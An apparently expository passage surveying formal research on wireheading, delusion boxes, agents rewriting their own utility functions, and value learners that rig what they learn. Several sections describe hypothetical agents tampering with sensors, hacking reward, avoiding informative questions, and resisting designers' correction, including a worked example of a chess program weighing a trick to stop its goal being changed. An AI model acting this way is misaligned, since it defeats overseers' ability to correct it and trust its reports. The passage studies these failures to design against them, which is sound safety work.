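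The agent has to infer that $r$ exists from its observations, which repeat in a seven-step cycle most of the time. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the model needs at least one more variable. Hibbard ran a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that an agent with this model and this utility function will not turn on the box. In the 2015 version, he gives the agent's accuracy as 0.99 with the box off and 0.5 with it on. The first figure looks slightly too low, because $r$ is $s$ delayed by one step, so an agent that has just seen $s$ knows the next $r$ for certain. If it uses the box for a single step, it must infer the missing $s$ from the rule, which is right 99 percent of the time. Even brief use of the box therefore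 reduces utility a little, and longer use reduces it more as the random reversals build up.

The proof assumes that the agent already has the correct model. Hibbard argues, but does not prove, that the agent is "very likely" to learn this model. It could fail if, for instance, the rare reversals of $s$ coincided by chance with one of its actions, and it learned a false connection between them. Longer training makes such coincidences less likely, but infinitely many are possible.

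### Why the box does not pay

Hibbard explains both results in the same way. The agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden state to get high utility, and it has to keep observing to make those estimates. Using the box destroys information that the agent needs.

This explanation fits his examples especially well because both agents get their utility by guessing correctly. For other agents, a more accurate estimate is useful only if it can improve a later decision. Suppose the cleaning robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and has no second chance. If it leaves the camera uncovered, it has a 0.8 chance of ending up certain that the room is clean and a 0.2 chance of ending up certain that it is dirty, so its expected utility is 0.8. Its expected utility is also 0.8 if it cleans the room and then switches the camera off.

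Now suppose the robot can clean a second time, which lowers its utility by 0.1. With the camera off, its best plan is always to clean twice, for an expected utility of $0.96-0.1=0.86$. With the camera on, it cleans again only if it sees a mess, which happens one time in five, so its expected utility is $0.96-0.02=0.94$. The camera raises expected utility by 0.08 because the robot can act on what it sees.

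The agent therefore has no motive to delude itself by using the box because, as in the camera example, a faked reading never raises a utility that depends only on the hidden state. It has a motive to avoid the box only if it could have used the true reading, since losing that reading would then lower its expected utility.

### When observation has no value

Hibbard points out that the second motive disappears in a deterministic world. Once the agent has an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without looking, so further observation has no value to it. The agent would then neither gain nor lose by using the box, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Hibbard replies in the 2015 book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly.

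Hibbard's own guessing game shows that randomness is not enough. The agent needs to see $s$ only on the step when it may change, so it can leave the box on for the other three steps and still average 0.875. Hibbard compares leaving the box on permanently with leaving it off, but an agent that used it three-quarters of the time would do as well as one that never used it. The agent has reason to protect only its view of the things that matter to its utility, and only when those things might change without its knowledge.

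An agent with a perfect model does no harm by its own standards when it deludes itself, since it still knows the state of the world. Delusion is dangerous when the model might be wrong. Hibbard's agent plans with a single program as if that program were certainly true, so it sees no value in observations that might prove the program false. An agent that wrongly believed its world to be deterministic could stop observing it and never discover the error. Mixing in the training function after the switch would give the agent a reason to keep checking its model, but Proposition 3 covers only the mature utility function.

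### When the model is wrong

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the design needs an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, he says that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

That mistake would soon become obvious, but a mistake about hidden variables might not. In the guessing game, suppose the agent first turned the box on near the end of training and left it on until the switch. It would never have seen the old value of $s$ return. A shorter program, with one variable that the box can set directly, would fit its history perfectly. In this model, the box changes the world itself. The agent would leave the box on, set $c$ to match its guesses and expect a utility of 1 at every step, but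 its guesses about the real $s$ would be right only half the time. All its predictions of $o$ would come true, so it would see no sign of a problem.

Training therefore has to include experience with the box, or with whatever stands between the agent and the world. Hibbard expects agents to experiment with the box to learn how it works. His examples show what happens after those experiments succeed, and he lists the lack of a proof for any broad class of agents as a limitation of his article.

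### Everitt and Hutter's general condition

Everitt and Hutter give a more general result in an appendix to their 2016 paper. They divide the state of the world into two parts, $s=(\check{s},d)$. The delusion $d$ is the condition of the agent's sensors, including any tampering, and the inner state $\check{s}$ is everything else, such as the position on a chessboard. They call a utility function inner-state-based if it gives the same score to any two states that differ only in $d$.

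For such a function, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check{s},\,d}P(\check{s},d\mid a)\,u(\check{s})=\sum_{\check{s}}P(\check{s}\mid a)\,u(\check{s}).$$

The second step sums the probabilities over all conditions of the sensors, which is possible because $u$ does not depend on them. The proof covers any environment, random or not. Two actions with the same effects on the chessboard have the same value, even if one of them also jams the sensors.

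The theorem shows that tampering brings no gain, but not that it brings a loss. Everitt and Hutter's agent acts only once, so it has no later decision that might need its sensors. If jamming them had no drawbacks, the agent would be indifferent to doing it. The reason to keep them working has to come from something like Hibbard's argument about information.

Everitt and Hutter also show why the condition on $u$ is necessary. Let $u'(s)$ be the true result of a chess game, 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and define the agent's utility as

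$$u^{\text{RL}}(s)=d\big(u'(s)\big),$$

which is the result as the sensors report it. This is a perfectly good function of the state of the world, because the sensors are part of the world. An agent that expects to win 60 percent of its games by honest play, and to lose the rest, values honest play at $0.6-0.4=0.2$. If it jams the sensors at 1, its utility is 1 even when it loses. It acts just like a reward maximizer, so defining utility on states instead of observations is no protection unless the function also ignores the state of the sensors.

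A weaker version of the theorem allows for small errors. If the condition of the sensors can change the utility of a state by at most $\varepsilon$, then the value of every action is within $\varepsilon$ of its value with untampered sensors. Tampering can then affect the choice between two actions only if their values with untampered sensors differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$.

To get such functions, Everitt and Hutter suggest writing the state as a long string of bits, applying the same scoring rule to every short stretch of it, and adding up the results. The sensors would occupy only a few stretches, so they would have little effect on the total. This assumes that the string is laid out like the real world, that people care about all parts of the world about equally, and that the delusion affects only a small part of the string. An agent that could build itself more sensors might be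 able to violate the last assumption. Everitt and Hutter leave the plausibility of this approach to further research and suggest that the construction might be unnecessary.

They present their theorem as a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. In a footnote, they report that he considers his functions "different in spirit" from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both. The footnote doesn't give his reasons, but two differences are clear. The theorem takes the division between the world and the sensors as given, while Hibbard's agent has to discover it. His utility functions can also refer to the agent's actions, as both of his examples do.

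### Mennen's variant of AIXI

Mennen, who had criticized utility functions over histories for requiring perfect penalties, proposed another alternative in 2012. In AIXI's theory, the environment's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. Mennen therefore let the utility function score this pair directly:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m}U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

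He derived this formula from AIXI's by moving the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs, which does not change the formula's value, and then replacing the sum of rewards with $U$. The observations still determine which programs remain possible, but $U$ scores what happens in each program, including the parts the agent cannot see.

Mennen's agent needs no training period. It keeps every program that fits its history instead of settling on a single model, so it has a reason to keep observing as long as those programs differ in ways that matter to its decisions. This avoids the overconfidence of Hibbard's agent. However, Mennen's agent is incomputable, like AIXI, and $U$ has to be able to score every possible program.

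Mennen was responding to Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, and Heinisch raised two objections. One was that Mennen's formula is a special case of hers. Mennen agreed, after correcting the weights she had used. Averaging $U$ over the programs that fit a given history, each weighted by its probability, gives a utility function over histories. Hay and Hibbard used the same kind of average.

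Heinisch also objected that someone still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box, so the problem had only been reworded. Mennen thought that AIXI could handle this easily, because one program might imitate another's messages to the agent while doing something else in the background, and AIXI would consider both. He was right about that, but AIXI would avoid the imitation only if $U$ gave that program a lower score. For the cleaning robot, $U$ would have to recognize a clean room in any program that contained one, however the program represented it.

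## Would such an agent change its own utility function?

The utility function never changes in the formulas of Dewey, Hibbard and Mennen. In a physical machine it would be code, and a capable agent might find a way to edit it. The cleaning robot could give itself a new utility function that assigns 1 to every history, and it would then have no reason to clean.

Rewriting the utility function is a different failure from covering the camera. A robot that covers its camera keeps its old goal but judges its success from false evidence, while one that rewrites its utility function adopts an easier goal, even if its sensors still work perfectly. A design can prevent one failure without preventing the other. For example, the robot that counts "clean" readings might refuse any change to its utility function and still cover its camera.

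### Judging a change by the present utility function

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent considering a change to its goal would evaluate the change with its current utility function. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would then work against what it now wants. The agent can foresee this while it still loves books, so it would refuse the change.

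This way of judging is current-utility evaluation, and Dewey relied on it when he answered Welch in 2011.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already made it a design rule that the agent judges any change to its utility function by its present one. A Gödel machine is a self-improving program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite yields more utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. When asked whether the machine might switch to a bogus utility function that promised big rewards, Schmidhuber answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful by its present utility function.

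The Gödel machine also shows that this rule does little to prevent the other failure. In Schmidhuber's main example, the machine's utility is the expected sum of its future rewards, so it is a reward maximizer. He mentions environments in which the best way to collect reward is to repeat a single pleasure-giving action forever. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, and this would be an improvement according to its original utility function.

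Omohundro listed three exceptions to his argument. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by counting how long the stored function has the value zero. An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let its opponents see this, which may deter them from harming it. Omohundro credited this last exception to Carl Shulman and found it more interesting than the others. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he also described a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals. In all of these cases the agent fails to preserve its goals, but it still judges the change by its current utility function and makes it because it scores higher under that function.

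### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard gave the argument a mathematical form in his 2012 article. He defined a policy $\pi$ as a rule that maps each history to a pair, $\pi(h)=\langle a',\pi'\rangle$, where $a'$ is the next action and $\pi'$ is the policy that the agent will use afterward. The agent can thus replace its whole way of making decisions at every step. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),$$

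where $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, and $v(\pi',ha')$ averages over the observations that might follow $a'$. The same $u$ scores every step, whatever policy is choosing the actions by then. Hibbard's agent, $\pi^*$, picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 states that the next policy it picks is always $\pi^*$ itself, under three conditions.

One condition is a constant discount rate. With other kinds of discounting, an agent can disagree with its later self. For example, it might now prefer 3 units of utility in eleven steps to 2 units in ten, but expect that in ten steps it will take the 2 units immediately instead of waiting one more step for 3. This gives it a reason to change its future policy now.

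The environment must also be unable to read or modify the agent's program. If opponents could read it, the agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function, as in Omohundro's example. Opponents who could modify the program could change the agent regardless of what it chose.

Finally, the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Hibbard considers this reasonable, since self-modification takes effort and there is no point in it without an improvement.

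The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that switching to some other policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then, after some later observation, $\pi'$ would have to make a better choice than $\pi^*$. But at that point $\pi^*$ picks the best of all pairs of an action and a policy, including the pair $\pi'$ would pick, so $\pi'$ cannot do better.

The proof works for any utility function, model-based or not. Hibbard argues that an agent that never chooses to change itself can still improve its predictions, because it learns them from its history rather than choosing the beliefs that would bring the most utility, and the framework already includes that learning.

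### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined how the result depends on the way an agent calculates value. They model two kinds of change. In policy modification, each action includes a choice of the agent's next policy. In utility modification, each action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. The agent can make any such change at any time. They chose this generous assumption because an agent that keeps its utility function under it should also do so when it has fewer opportunities to change.

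Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text, such as "Knight F3". A bug in the interface also accepts a command that resets the program's utility function to a constant 1. Whether the program uses this command depends on how it values actions, and Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions:

$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]\end{aligned}$$

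Here $Q$ is the value of an action, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what the agent might observe next, and $V$ is the value of everything after that. The agent's present utility function and policy are $u_t$ and $\pi$, and those it will have after the action are $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every future step by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self will act differently.

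Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the program earns an average utility of 0.6 per step by playing chess. A constant utility of $x$ per step is worth $x/(1-0.9)=10x$ in total, so honest play is worth 6. The three agents value the command as follows:

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of setting utility to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its utility function |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
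| Realistic | 6 | About 0 | Keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step after the change, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to play the same moves whether or not it makes the change. The realistic agent foresees that its future self will consider all moves equally good and have no reason to win. If that future self earns nothing by the present utility function, the change is worth at most 0.6, from the one move the agent makes as it issues the command.

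Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a constant utility of 1 is always optimal, because this achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Afterward, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. They leave open which would happen.

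An ignorant agent has no motive to change itself or to avoid changing itself, so it could make a harmful change by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified its own policy, and an ignorant rover would not count the damage as a loss.

### What the 2016 theorem adds

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act badly after just one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, this one case lowers the new policy's expected value below that of the old policy. An optimal agent therefore does not adopt the new policy, and the same argument applies at each later step.

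Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, and he needed the rule about strict gains to ensure that the agent followed it. This is a weak guarantee. It holds even for an ignorant agent, because all modifications are tied and leaving itself alone is therefore one of its optimal policies. But without Hibbard's rule, the agent could break the tie by wrecking itself. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. A realistic agent might still rewrite its code to run faster, but it will not adopt a policy that plays worse chess.

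This result does not require the utility function to penalize self-modification. In the model, utility depends only on the agent's observations and its actions in the world, not on changes it makes to itself. The designer therefore does not have to write a penalty that deters harmful changes but permits useful ones.

The theorem has limits, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. They assume the agent knows what each modification will do. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy could be terrible in situations that never arise. The theorem also does not stop the chess program from hacking the software that reports who won, since this would leave its utility function untouched. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because they are defined as maximizing it. The theorem is most useful as a guide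 to which definition a designer should choose.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without failing at means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends. They distinguish this from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and a chess player who gives up the goal of winning will win fewer games. But once the player has given up that goal, they no longer have any reason to take the means to it, so they are not failing to pursue any goal they have.

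One commenter, in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, replied that AI systems will plausibly have preferences of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big],$$

where $V_{t_0}$ stands for the agent's values at the present time $t_0$, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at each later time. Apart from the discount, this is the realistic definition of value. An agent with these preferences has a reason against dropping its goal at the moment of decision, when it still has the goal. The commenter expects people to build such agents because humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI systems that are not.

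The philosophers are right that goal preservation does not follow from maximization alone. The hedonistic agent consistently maximizes value as it defines it, yet it abandons its goal at the first opportunity. But the objection does not affect Dewey's or Hibbard's agents, because they score the whole future with their present utility function.

### Agents that make mistakes

The 2016 theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose expected value at the start may be up to $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, they recover the original theorem with a simpler proof. For any $\varepsilon$ above 0, however small, the agent's loss can become very large later.

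Suppose the chess program's errors, measured from the first step, lose at most 0.1 of the 6 in utility it expects from honest play. It considers changing into a program that plays normally for 39 steps and then never plays properly again. Measured from step 40, the change loses the full 6. Measured from the first step, the discounted loss is only $6\times0.9^{39}$, or about 0.099. This is within the permitted error, so the agent might make the change.

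In general, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. The expected loss at step $t$ can therefore be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which grows exponentially until there is nothing left to lose. An agent that cannot modify itself, and that comes within 0.1 of the best value whenever it makes a decision, does not deteriorate like this. At step 40 it is still within 0.1 of the best.

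The loss might not matter to designers who discount the future as steeply as the agent does, because, discounted to the start, it is never more than $\varepsilon$. But it matters if they care about the long run and gave the agent a discount only to make planning easier.

Errors in an agent's knowledge are less dangerous than errors in its choice of actions. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, Tětek and colleagues show that it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it loses at most 0.2, however long it runs. They prove similar limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or a discount that is too steep. The losses are limited because these agents refuse any modification they judge to be worse, and their judgments are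 nearly right.

Tětek and colleagues present the exponential loss only as a worst case. Their agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, and it does not know its own error rate; if it did, it might be more cautious. They also assume that no human operator can correct the agent. Correction would be the obvious remedy, but current-utility evaluation makes it harder.

### Resistance to correction

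An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes in it. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives*, a chess robot's owner wants it to play checkers as well, and the robot resists because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents and expect such an agent to oppose designers who want to fix a badly specified utility function.

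The chess program example shows how strong this motive could be. If the designers replace chess with some other goal, the utility of the program's future, measured by its present utility function, falls from 6 to about 0. A trick with a one-third chance of stopping them would add about 2 to its expected utility, so the program would use the trick if the resulting lost games reduced its utility by less than that.

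This follows from applying the same evaluation to changes other people make, which the 2016 theorem does not cover because in its model only the agent can change its utility function. It also depends on what else the agent values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that resist being switched off. Even if survival helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it might not help with all of its goals taken together, so the argument for resistance needs substantial additional assumptions.

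For example, if the chess program lost 7 units of utility by obstructing its designers, it would let them change it. But the designers would have to write this penalty correctly in advance, and they want to correct the program because they wrote something else incorrectly. The program would also look for ways to keep playing chess that did not count as obstruction. Mennen raised this difficulty about penalties for tampering.

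An agent motivated to preserve its present utility function can also undermine features that its designers built in on purpose. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might remove its own tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions typically lowers its expected utility. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, the agent would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

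## Can an agent learn its utility function from reward without steering what it learns?

Dewey proposed value learners for designers who cannot write down the right utility function in advance. A value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which of them is right. It plans like an observation-utility maximizer, but it scores each complete history $h$ by

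$$\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $P_2(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given everything in $h$. A separate distribution, $P_1$, predicts what the agent will observe. The designer has to supply $P_2$, which means deciding what counts as evidence about values.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's design with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery adds 1 to utility, and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged plans by its current utility function, which weights the two destinations equally, delivering to either would be worth 0.5 whatever it learned, so finding out would only lose 0.1. Dewey's agent instead judges each future by the probabilities it would have at the end of that future. It expects 0.9 from finding out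 and 0.5 from guessing, so it finds out.

A value learner therefore has no general motive to stop learning, unlike an agent that judges everything by its present utility function. It also gains nothing by editing its stored utility function, because it plans with $P_2$, a fixed rule about histories that the edit does not change. But it might try to influence what it learns by arranging its experience. If the home were much closer than the office, the drone might prefer evidence that its customer was at home.

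### When a value learner cannot steer

Dewey wrote in a footnote that a value learner cannot purposely shift the probabilities of its utility functions. This follows from the same rule of probability that kept the cleaning robot from covering its camera:

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(U\mid a,o)=P(U\mid a)=P(U).$$

The expression on the left is the probability the agent expects to assign to $U$ after taking action $a$ and seeing the result. It equals $P(U\mid a)$ if the agent's predictions and its beliefs about values are parts of a single coherent distribution. $P(U\mid a)$ equals $P(U)$ if the agent's actions have no effect on which utility function is right. Under these conditions, the agent can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to move the probabilities in a direction it chooses. The drone expects to end up certain of "home" half the time and certain of "work" half the time, however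 it investigates.

Dewey's formula does not enforce either condition, since the designer chooses $P_1$ and $P_2$ separately. Even a coherent agent can steer what it learns if its actions affect which utility function counts as right. Suppose the designers define the right utility function as whatever people approve of after the agent has acted. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing such designs by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrote human brains. This agent would press it if the rewritten people approved of an easier goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of interference feedback tampering.

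### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows what can happen when an agent's beliefs about values do not match its predictions. The agent in the paper gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts the cakes it bakes and one that counts the people it kills. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmer which utility function is right, and it would accept the answer completely.

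Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cake, bake one and score 1. If it does not ask, its probabilities stay at one half each, and killing three people scores $0.5\times3=1.5$. The agent therefore does not ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to get the answer.

The mistake is in the probabilities of one half. An agent that knows what the answer will be, and knows that the answer settles the question, should already be certain of cake. Asking and not asking would then both be worth 1. Armstrong turned this into a requirement he called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function afterward must equal the probability it gives that function now.

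He also showed that this requirement is too weak. In another version of the example, the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. It will then make three of whichever is easier, for an expected score of 1.5. Suppose a reliable source can tell it beforehand that the right option is the harder one. If it listened, it would make one of the harder option, for a score of 1, so it refuses to listen. Yet listening would leave the probability of each utility function at one half on average, because the agent doesn't know which option is harder.

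What listening changes is the probability of a utility function given a particular fact. If cakes are easy, the statement lowers the probability of the cake function from one half to zero. Armstrong therefore strengthened the requirement to cover every fact $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U\mid f,a)\big]=P(U\mid f).$$

A single coherent distribution satisfies this if the agent's actions affect neither the right utility function nor the fact in question. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent in general, and he thought the stronger requirement might be too strict to be useful.

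*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an agent that exploits the weaker requirement. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function gives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to get the other side's reward function instead. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without this swap, so the swap conserves expected ethics. But the agent is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. If it would win 60 percent of its games when trying to win and can lose whenever it wants, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 1. The stronger requirement forbids the swap because, when the coin assigns the agent white, the swap changes the probability of white's reward function from 1 to 0.

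### Values as facts about the environment

Armstrong and his coauthors call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. The chess example is unriggable. They call a process uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment, and $R$ is a reward function that the agent itself uses to score histories, as it would use a utility function. The environment determines how probable each $R$ is. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about the environment, but not which environment it is in.

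Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: every unriggable process gives the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the matching process can require strange reward functions, such as, in one of their examples, one and a half times a banker's reward minus half a doctor's. The theorem therefore does not make unriggable learning safe, as the chess swap shows.

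The banker and the doctor come from a small experiment in which a simulated child asks its parents about a career. A banker gets 10 for reaching some money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. A counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it does. The experimenters treat the mother's answer as correct.

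| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
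| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent walks to its mother to ask a question whose answer it already knows. Going straight to the money would have earned 0.4 more under both reward functions, but the agent's rule gives full weight to banking only after it has asked. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because it already knows the answer and would prefer a different one. In the third row, the learning process is unriggable, so the agent cannot favor either career, but it asks the nearer parent and gets the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree. The standard agent does as well as the counterfactual one only in the last row, where the process is uninfluenceable.

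The counterfactual agent is like someone told to maximize the reward function that people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this tells it nothing about what people would have put there. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable this way, but the designers need a sensible default course of events, the agent has to work out what would have happened in it, and someone has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent".

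The designers also have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

Armstrong had suggested a way to keep the ability to modify an agent's goal in his 2015 paper. When the designers replace the utility function $u$ with $v$, the agent's new utility function becomes

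$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u).$$

The subtracted term is the utility the agent expects from $v$ after the change, and the added term is the utility it would have expected from $u$ if the change had failed. The chess program in the previous section expected a utility of 6 from playing on. With this compensation, it also expects 6 if its designers change its goal, whether the expected utility under the new goal is 2 or 20. It therefore has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to maintain the equipment its designers use to make the change, and it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its current goal.

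### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter applied the idea of conserving expected ethics to an agent that learns its utility function from reward. In value reinforcement learning (VRL), the agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues an inner reward, $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives only the observed reward,

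$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ describes what the sensors do to the signal in state $s$. Working sensors leave the inner reward unchanged. Sensors that the agent has jammed at 1 turn every inner reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ is about what will happen, with $B(s\mid a)$ for the state that an action leads to and $B(r\mid s)$ for the reward that the agent will observe there. The distribution $C$ is about values. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and

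$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

is the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. When the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ a different value and scales up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. The result is $C(u\mid s,r)$.

Everitt and Hutter first consider an agent that is free to take any action and chooses the one with the highest

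$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r).$$

Here $\bar u(s,r)$ is the value of $s$ averaged over the utility functions in the pool, each weighted by its updated probability $C(u\mid s,r)$. Like Dewey's agent, this one judges each outcome by what it will believe about values afterward. Every utility function left in the pool after the observation gives $s$ the value $r$, so the average is $r$ and the formula reduces to $\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)B(r\mid s)\,r$, the expected observed reward. The agent therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximizer, even though it treats reward only as evidence. The proof needs at least one utility function in the pool that gives $s$ the value $r$, because otherwise the agent would discard the whole pool and the formula would be undefined.

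The agent wrongly updates on the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, so it can jam its sensors at 1 and create false evidence that the resulting state is worth 1.

### The consistency constraint

In a state with working sensors, Everitt and Hutter assume that $B$ and $C$ agree. The agent should expect to observe a reward of 1 with the same probability that it gives to the state being worth 1. Jamming the sensors breaks this agreement, because $B(1\mid s)$ rises to 1 while $C(1\mid s)$ stays where it was. They call an action consistency-preserving if, for every state $s$ to which it might lead and every reward $r$,

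$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s),$$

and they let the agent choose only among such actions.

The proof that this removes the incentive to wirehead takes a few lines. The probability that the agent expects to give $u$ after a permitted action that leads to $s$ is

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,C(r\mid s)=C(u).$$

The first step replaces $B$ with $C$, which the constraint allows. The second works because $u$ gives $s$ exactly one value. If $r$ is that value, the updating rule makes $C(u\mid s,r)$ equal to $C(u)$ divided by $C(r\mid s)$, so the product is $C(u)$. Any other reward would rule $u$ out, so it adds nothing to the sum. Putting this result into the formula for $V(a)$ leaves

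$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent ranks permitted actions by the states they lead to, using its prior beliefs about values. The observed reward no longer affects this ranking, so the agent cannot gain by manipulating the evidence.

The agent can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to a person wondering whether there is milk in the fridge. Deciding to look should not change the person's estimate of how likely that is, but seeing milk should. Wireheading would be like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

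The agent could instead maximize the final formula directly, without the constraint. Over several steps, however, its goal would change after each reward, so it would have the same motive to stop learning as realistic agents. The constraint avoids this because the agent still evaluates outcomes by its future beliefs.

Since the constraint does not change $V$, the constrained agent still maximizes expected observed reward, but it chooses from a smaller set of actions. All of its protection comes from that restriction. The method is attractive because the agent only has to compare two probabilities, so the designer does not have to list the actions that count as wireheading or find the sensors in the agent's internal description of the world.

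### A chess game worth losing

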